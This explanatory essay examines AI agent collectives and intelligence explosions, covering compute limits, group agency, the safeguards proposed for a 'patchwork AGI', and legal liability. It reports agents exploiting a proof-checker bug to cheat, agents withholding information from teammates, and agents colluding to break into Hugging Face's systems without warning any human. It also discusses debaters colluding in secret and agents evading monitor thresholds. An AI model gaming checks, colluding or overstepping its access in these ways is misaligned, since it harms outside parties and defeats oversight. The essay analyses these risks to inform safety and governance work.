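The data cannot show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they used a news report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the pessimistic estimate badly wrong.

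Agents might avoid the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size gave reliable results, a company could run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size test. But in the pessimistic case, progress would keep accelerating only if agents kept improving at predicting large-scale results from small tests. Chan and colleagues consider such continued improvement plausible. More efficient algorithms would not be enough, because companies would also use them to train larger models, which would need larger experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the matter as unresolved and leaves limits on experimental compute out of its model.

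### Where the 124-fold figure comes from

The most striking evidence for a shortage of compute is Naam's comparison of OpenAI's researchers over time, in which tokens per researcher rose 124-fold but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Both numbers seem to come from OpenAI's report *Research acceleration*, but neither is in its text, so Naam presumably worked them out from its charts.

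The 124-fold rise started from very little. Willison describes a chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. If the 124-fold figure refers to that chart, spending began at about $5 a day, and a difference of a few dollars in that starting amount would change the multiple greatly.

OpenAI also compares the hours that agents and people work. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so people and agents together worked about four times as long as the people alone. If the number of experiments rose 1.6-fold over the same period, the exponent relating experiments to labour would be about a third. Measuring labour in tokens instead gives an exponent of about 0.1. Both results suggest sharply diminishing returns, but the token-based estimate exaggerates them.

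The number of experiments per "active experimenter" reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly since 2025, so agents may be only partly responsible. The company calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. Human decisions may be another limit, since agents used very few of their tokens on high-level planning and people still chose which ideas to pursue.

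### Waiting for the physical world

Agents can suggest a new law of physics in seconds, but testing it can go only as fast as the equipment allows. Genewein and colleagues note that chemical reactions take time and that heavy objects can't move arbitrarily fast. Living organisms and the weather are too complex to simulate accurately for long. An AI collective that designed better chips would still have to wait for a factory to make them.

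Human institutions face the same physical delays, so a collective could still make better use of whatever time and equipment it had. The delays matter more if a superintelligence must also finish in about a tenth of the time. Experts with ten years could run two five-year medical trials in succession, while a collective with one year could not finish the first. Physical delays therefore cast doubt on the premise that a collective would outperform people on virtually all tasks, though they matter much less in mathematics or software.

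### New concepts

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, argues that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts, because that requires a being with experience of the physical world. Current models learn concepts such as force and causality from people who have already put them into words. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much data as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reach general relativity without first having calculus or the idea of universal gravitation.

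Nobody can run that test as described, because too little text survives from before Newton. It also sets a very high standard, since no one person got from medieval physics to general relativity. That took many generations of scientists, who could do experiments and build on one another's ideas. In a fair comparison, the agents would have laboratories and a long time to work together.

Recent proofs in mathematics do not settle the question. Proving a famous conjecture can require a very original construction, but people have already supplied the conjecture and most of the concepts needed to state it. Lerchner's barrier concerns the earlier step of noticing a pattern in the world and inventing a useful concept to describe it.

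Genewein and colleagues suggest that a large collective might be superintelligent even if the barrier kept each member at a human level. This could happen if agents could form new concepts, even very rarely, because more agents would have more chances to find one. If agents could not form such concepts at all, a billion of them would do no better than one, and the collective would depend on people or a different kind of AI for its basic ideas.

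### Results that nobody can judge

Genewein and colleagues warn that a large group working hard to satisfy an automated test may find faults in the test before finding a real solution. They describe this happening in the experiment by Paglieri and colleagues, where agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to punish the cheats.

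Evaluating agents becomes harder when they surpass the people who would normally judge their work. One solution is to have agents compete in contests where one side wins and the other loses, because nobody then needs to know the best possible answer. Another is to give them an open-ended goal that they can never fully achieve, such as scientific progress, though useful feedback may be rare and slow.

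If verifiers improve much faster in some fields than in others, a collective might become superhuman in mathematics and programming while its work in history or public policy remained hard to judge. More agents would produce more arguments in those subjects, but the collective might not be able to tell which were best. It would then fail the requirement to exceed human institutions on virtually all tasks, or nobody could show that it had met it.

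### A society of people and agents

Many researchers reject the idea of an intelligence explosion, and *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the field as divided over whether recursive improvement is possible. Evans and colleagues do expect an intelligence explosion, but they think the usual picture of one godlike machine is "almost certainly wrong". They imagine eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions, with intelligence "growing like a city". One person might direct many agents, or one AI might serve many people. An agent with a hard problem could start copies of itself to work on parts of the problem, and those copies could do the same.

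On this account, if the most capable organisations contain both people and agents, there may be no purely artificial collective to compare with the best human institution, as the fourth premise requires. Evans and colleagues therefore want researchers to put as much effort into designing institutions for agents as into designing the agents themselves.

The claim that earlier leaps in intelligence were social relies on larger primate groups, language, and the combination of writing, law and bureaucracy. The primate example draws on Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, which links larger groups to a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. This example is weaker than it looks because group size and individual brains increased together.

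Even if their account of the past is right, people may not remain necessary members of such a society. A company will keep people in its teams while they improve the results, or while the law or its customers require them. If agents became better than people at every role, companies would keep people only for legal or social reasons.

The network scientist Petter Holme wrote a friendly but sceptical reply, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. Groups can make their members more foolish as well as more intelligent, and Holme sees the falling returns from academic science as a sign that collective intelligence does not scale well. He suggests that collective intelligence may have outweighed collective stupidity while humanity built up its present knowledge, and that the two may now be in balance. AI that learned from that knowledge might then get stuck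 at the same point. Holme presents this as a possibility that nobody has ruled out, but he distrusts arguments from human society in general, including this one. Agents may soon develop in ways that make the comparison useless.

Holme's challenge to the organisation premise is fair, but falling returns do not show that a group has stopped becoming more capable. Chip makers kept up the pace, although they needed 18 times as many researchers to do it. A collective can sustain a similar decline in output per member if its members cost little enough to run. If agents stop resembling human society, that could help or hinder the collective, since they might avoid some human mistakes and make new ones.

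### Institutions that set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take AI's potential seriously but expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly it transforms society. They contrast this with "technological determinism", the view that a superintelligence would sweep aside human and organisational obstacles. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that even electricity and the internet were "normal" technologies in this sense.

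Their position is compatible with all four premises. A collective could design better treatments than any medical institution and still have to wait for regulators to approve them and hospitals to retrain their staff. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion much more seriously, also accept that superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress significantly, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

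The delay should be shortest inside AI companies. Within months, OpenAI's researchers went from using agents lightly to using them every day. They work mostly on computers, their employer builds the agents, and they need no outside approval to try a new coding tool. A hospital, for example, has none of these advantages. AI could therefore improve rapidly within a few companies while most other organisations changed slowly. The companies' progress would slow only when they needed something from outside, such as chips, electricity or permission to build a data centre.

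### One stronger model

Some people expect better models to make large groups unnecessary. Noah Smith doubts that the limits on swarms matter much while the underlying models keep improving, and Noam Brown attributes the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem mainly to the model. This view is compatible with the four premises, but it implies that a developer might reach superintelligence sooner by improving one agent than by organising a million.

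Better models remove the need for some teams. If one agent can already solve a problem reliably, running a hundred copies only adds cost. But if a new agent could do the work of 100 of its predecessors, its owner could either replace them with one copy and save money, or run 100 copies on harder problems. AI companies have so far used much of the benefit of better technology for more ambitious work.

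Some tasks would also require many copies of even a very good model. For one copy to do in a year what 30,000 experts do in ten, it would have to be about 68,000 times as productive as a copy that worked without a break at an expert's pace. That seems far-fetched for work such as checking every component of an aircraft, where there is a great deal to do. It is easier to imagine for a problem that depends on one new idea, which a better mind might find in a day even if tens of thousands of experts had missed it for ten years.

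## Goals and responsibility in a collective

A developer can test what a single powerful model tries to achieve before releasing it. Testing each member of a collective may not be enough, because the group might pursue a goal that none of its members has. It may also be unclear who is responsible if the group does harm.

### The discursive dilemma

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups, such as companies and states, are agents in their own right. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List gives three conditions for being an agent: beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the ability to act on those goals in line with those beliefs. A company can meet these conditions through its official forecasts, its targets and the staff who carry out its plans. List does not count workers on strike as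 a group agent, even though they act together, because each of them still decides what to do.

A group's beliefs can't always match what most of its members believe. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, explain why with an example from legal scholarship. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

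| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is the discursive dilemma. If the court votes only on the premises, it must find the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. If it votes only on the conclusion, it must find the defendant not liable, although most of the judges reject each possible reason for that ruling.

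A group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They agree that they should do so if the danger is serious, the equipment works and they can afford the loss. Each employee doubts a different one of these points, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each point, so the company will approve the sacrifice if it decides by voting on the points separately.

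List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure can always produce complete and consistent group judgements if it meets three conditions: it accepts any consistent set of individual views, treats all members equally, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the members' views on that question. Voting on the premises breaks the last condition, because the court's view on liability then depends on what the judges think about the contract and the breach. The members' views still determine the group's view, but the group's view on one question can depend on the members' views on others, a relation that *Group Agency* calls "holistic supervenience".

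If three agents each had an independent 50% chance of accepting each of two premises, their majority votes would contradict one another about 9% of the time. For a very large group, the figure would approach 25%. Copies that have read the same evidence will usually agree, so such contradictions should be rare among them. They are more likely when each agent has seen different evidence.

Treating a group as one agent can also hide what its members are doing. Judge 1 believes the contract was valid but the defendant did not break it. If the court votes on the premises, Judge 1 can get the defendant cleared by pretending to think the contract was invalid. Explaining the ruling properly would require knowing about that tactic.

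### A causal test for collective agency

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose counting a group as a collective agent if treating it as one rational agent with a goal correctly predicts what it does.

The test compares two models of the same group. A detailed model includes every member, with its own aims and choices. A simple model replaces the members with one agent that chooses whatever best serves a single goal. The researcher then makes a change to the detailed model, such as altering some members' preferences, and translates it into a change to the simple one. If y is the original change and ω(y) its translation, the group passes when

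the group's behaviour after y = the single agent's behaviour after ω(y)

for every change the researcher wants to consider. The simple model therefore has to predict how the group would respond to new circumstances, as well as fit what it has already done. Jørgensen and colleagues also exclude trivial cases. A stone fits the description of an agent that likes all outcomes equally, but that description predicts nothing useful.

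A common design in reinforcement learning has two parts that together seek reward, though neither part aims for it alone. An "actor" chooses the actions that a "critic" rates most highly, while the critic is trained only to predict rewards accurately. When the critic's predictions are good, the actor chooses whatever earns the most reward, and its choices change if the rewards change, so the pair passes the test as a single agent that seeks reward.

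Agents that share a goal can still do worse than a single agent would. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both score 2 points if they both choose 1, 1 point if they both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent in charge of both choices would pick 1 and 1. Two separate agents can get stuck at 0 and 0, because either one would lose by switching alone. They would both choose 1 if each assumed that the other would also do what was best for both. Copies of one model might find this easier, since each has good reason to expect the other to reason as it does, but Jørgensen and colleagues leave that question for later research.

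They also used the test to measure how closely groups resemble single agents. In a simulation, 1,000 citizens in five countries decided how much pollution to allow. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and used the simple model to predict each country's new pollution level. They compared the model's errors with those of a baseline that assumed the level would stay the same.

| How each country decides | Change in prediction error from treating countries as single agents |
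|---|---|
| Payments encourage citizens to state their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit | 95.0% lower |
| The country adopts the median vote | 88.6% lower |
| One randomly chosen citizen decides | 9.3% higher |

The citizens were the same each time, so how they made decisions determined whether a country behaved like an agent. A country whose policy depends on a randomly chosen citizen has no stable goal to predict.

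Real agents would be harder to test than these simulated citizens, whose preferences followed simple equations. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying the method to safety schemes in which two AI systems debate to help a judge find the truth. If the debaters secretly worked together, they would behave like one agent, and the judge could no longer rely on them to expose each other's errors.

### Shared aims and shared flaws

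Employees' private interests often conflict with their employer's goals, whereas agents have no careers to protect. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) adds that a collective of copies of one model should have fewer conflicting aims among its members.

Instructions and rewards can still lead copies of a model to work against each other. In an experiment described earlier, agents rewarded only for their own answers withheld information from their teammates. Companies that run the same model may also give their copies opposing goals.

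Private interests can also protect an organisation. An accountant may refuse to falsify the accounts for fear of losing a professional licence or going to prison. An AI agent has neither fear, so whether it refuses depends on its training and instructions. Every copy of the agent also shares any flaw left by that training.

If 20 employees notice a fraud and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 88%. If they were instead 20 copies of a model that would all make the same decision, the chance of a report would remain 10%. Real copies would probably fall between these figures, because they have different instructions and see different evidence. Some agents in the research swarm that cheated did object.

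OpenAI reported that in July 2026, AI agents meant to work separately in a test it was running coordinated and broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer, reports that the evaluation group METR found no evidence that any of about 1,200 agents had tried to warn a human.

### A patchwork AGI

Some large collectives may have no single owner. Tomašev and colleagues argue that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents none of which is an AGI by itself. For example, several specialised agents might together produce a financial report that none could produce alone. If the network could assemble a suitable team for almost any task that people do, it would be generally intelligent as a whole.

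The argument is partly economic, since businesses will often choose a cheap specialist over an expensive general model. Common technical standards also let agents from different companies find and use one another. A patchwork AGI could develop gradually, or appear suddenly when someone introduced a better coordinator. It could arise without anyone intending to build it, so people might not test it or even notice that it existed.

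Whether a network reaches AGI before a single model does depends on how long individual agents have large gaps in their abilities. According to the paper, published in December 2025, most models could handle software tasks of less than three hours. OpenAI says its agents can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. A single AGI therefore looks more likely to come first than it did then, though networks of such systems would still need safeguards.

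Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection, so that if one fails, another may still work.

| Layer | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Agents trade in a controlled environment, where "circuit breakers" slow or stop them if activity surges | Every useful connection to the outside world could also let harm out |
| Safety of each agent | Agents must resist manipulation, and people must be able to stop them | Safe agents may cost more and lose business to unsafe ones |
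| Monitoring | Software looks for clusters of agents that are becoming unusually capable together | Agents may learn to stay just below a known alarm threshold |
| Regulation | Governments set liability rules and prevent any group from gathering too much compute | Whoever gained control of the central authority could disable the safeguards |

Under one proposal, a market could charge agents for filling a shared database with repetitive text, which makes it harder for others to find what they need. An entry that was 95% redundant would incur a high fee, while a new and verifiable entry would incur a low one.

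The layers provide strong protection only if they tend to fail for different reasons. If copies of one model traded, monitored the market and judged whether contracts had been fulfilled, one flaw could defeat several layers at once. Human overseers might catch the flaw, but they could not read every message in a fast market.

Many of these safeguards do not exist yet. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), another proposal for governing economies of agents, acknowledges that its design monitors individual agents and pairs but cannot detect a larger group developing general intelligence.

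### Reliability through separate roles

A single owner can build safeguards into an organisation more easily than regulators can impose them on a network. Waites (2026) argues in *Artificial Organisations* that AI developers should copy the way human institutions cope with unreliable people. Companies have auditors check accounts that others prepared, and journals often hide authors' names from reviewers. These arrangements reduce the need to trust any one person.

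Waites tested the idea with a system for writing documents. One agent, the Composer, writes a draft from a set of sources. A Corroborator rejects the draft if the sources don't support every claim. A Critic then judges the argument without seeing the sources, because a reviewer who knows that good evidence exists may overlook a poor explanation. A human reviewer told not to read the sources could do so anyway, but the Critic can't, whatever its instructions say, because it has no software function for opening them.

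The system completed 69% of the 474 writing tasks it attempted, at an average cost of $0.29 per completed task. The Corroborator checked 733 drafts and rejected 52% of them for containing at least one unsupported claim. It once rejected six drafts in a row about the system itself because the documents it could consult did not prove that the features described existed, although some of them did. The 52% therefore does not measure how often the Composer made false statements.

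In one task, the system had to write a literature review using only a list of search results. The Composer first invented themes for the papers, and the Corroborator rejected the draft. The Critic gave a later draft, which only listed the papers, 28 out of 100. The Composer then refused to invent the missing analysis and offered four alternatives. The Critic gave this version 85, the score needed to pass.

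Across 98 projects with full records, the Critic's scores rose by an average of 24.9 points between the first draft and the last. Waites also reports this as an average improvement of 79%, but that figure gives great weight to drafts with low first scores. A rise from 28 to 92, for example, counts as an improvement of 229%. The system also kept revising until the Critic gave a score of at least 85 or the project ended, so successful projects had to finish with high scores.

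Waites did not compare the system with a single agent that wrote and checked its own work, so the results do not show how much the separate roles helped. A person also supervised the work throughout. Every agent ran on a model from the Claude 4.5 family. Hiding the sources from one agent stops it from relying on them, but does not remove a mistaken belief that all the agents learned in training.

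### Who answers for a temporary team

The law treats a corporation as a person that can own property, sign contracts and defend itself in court. Its directors have legal duties, and the corporation usually still exists when someone brings a complaint against it. If its employees harm a customer in the course of their work, the customer can generally claim against the company without proving which employee was to blame.

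Kolt (2026) points out in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents have no such legal status. Kolt imagines a start-up founder who gives three agents a job each and leaves them unsupervised. The first collects data from websites, the second studies patents to design a product, and the third prepares forecasts for investors. The agents might break a website's terms of use, copy a protected invention or mislead the investors.

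Holding the founder liable could be difficult. The rule that employers are liable for their employees' actions developed for human employees, who can commit legal wrongs themselves. Fraud also normally requires someone to have known that a statement was false, or not to have cared whether it was true, and the founder may never have read the forecast.

Making the team a legal person would not help much by itself, because the team would have no money to pay compensation and its coordinator might have shut it down before anyone discovered the harm. Tomašev and colleagues instead want every agent in a market to have a permanent identity tied to a person or company. The rule would also cover agents that other agents create, so an owner could not escape responsibility by letting a coordinator do the hiring. Before taking on risky work, an agent would have to deposit a bond, which could go to the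 victim if the agent acted maliciously or negligently. Insurance could cover losses when responsibility was unclear.

These measures work best when one owner controls the whole team. Suppose an online shop's coordinator hires a data-reading agent from a second company, and that agent runs on a third company's model. The agent summarises the payment records correctly but leaves out a detail, and the coordinator misreads the summary and refunds the wrong customers. Identity records would show who owned each agent, but not how the companies should share the loss. Tomašev and colleagues take corporate law as a model because it holds a firm liable as a single body, but these three companies never formed a firm.

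Philosophers disagree about whether the corporate model suits AI. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that holding organisations responsible can fill "responsibility gaps", in which a group causes harm but its members each bear too little of the blame. List's later paper on AI proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can act as moral agents or someone has agreed to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply, objects that engineers cannot be expected to build moral AI and that there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that an agreement to accept liability fills the gap only if there is already a good reason to hold the party accepting it responsible.

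Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reject the comparison between corporations and AI agents because the two differ too much. One practical difference is how they can be punished. A fine costs a company's shareholders money, and a court can ban its directors from running other companies, but shutting down a temporary team of AI agents only does what its owner already planned to do.

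Two recent US state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, place duties on AI developers. Kolt notes that both cover the risk that a model will do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

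The New York law would not cover a small company that builds a team from someone else's models. Reporting an incident also does not settle who should compensate the victims. Someone harmed by a temporary team may therefore have to find out who set it to work and then rely on older contract and negligence laws.
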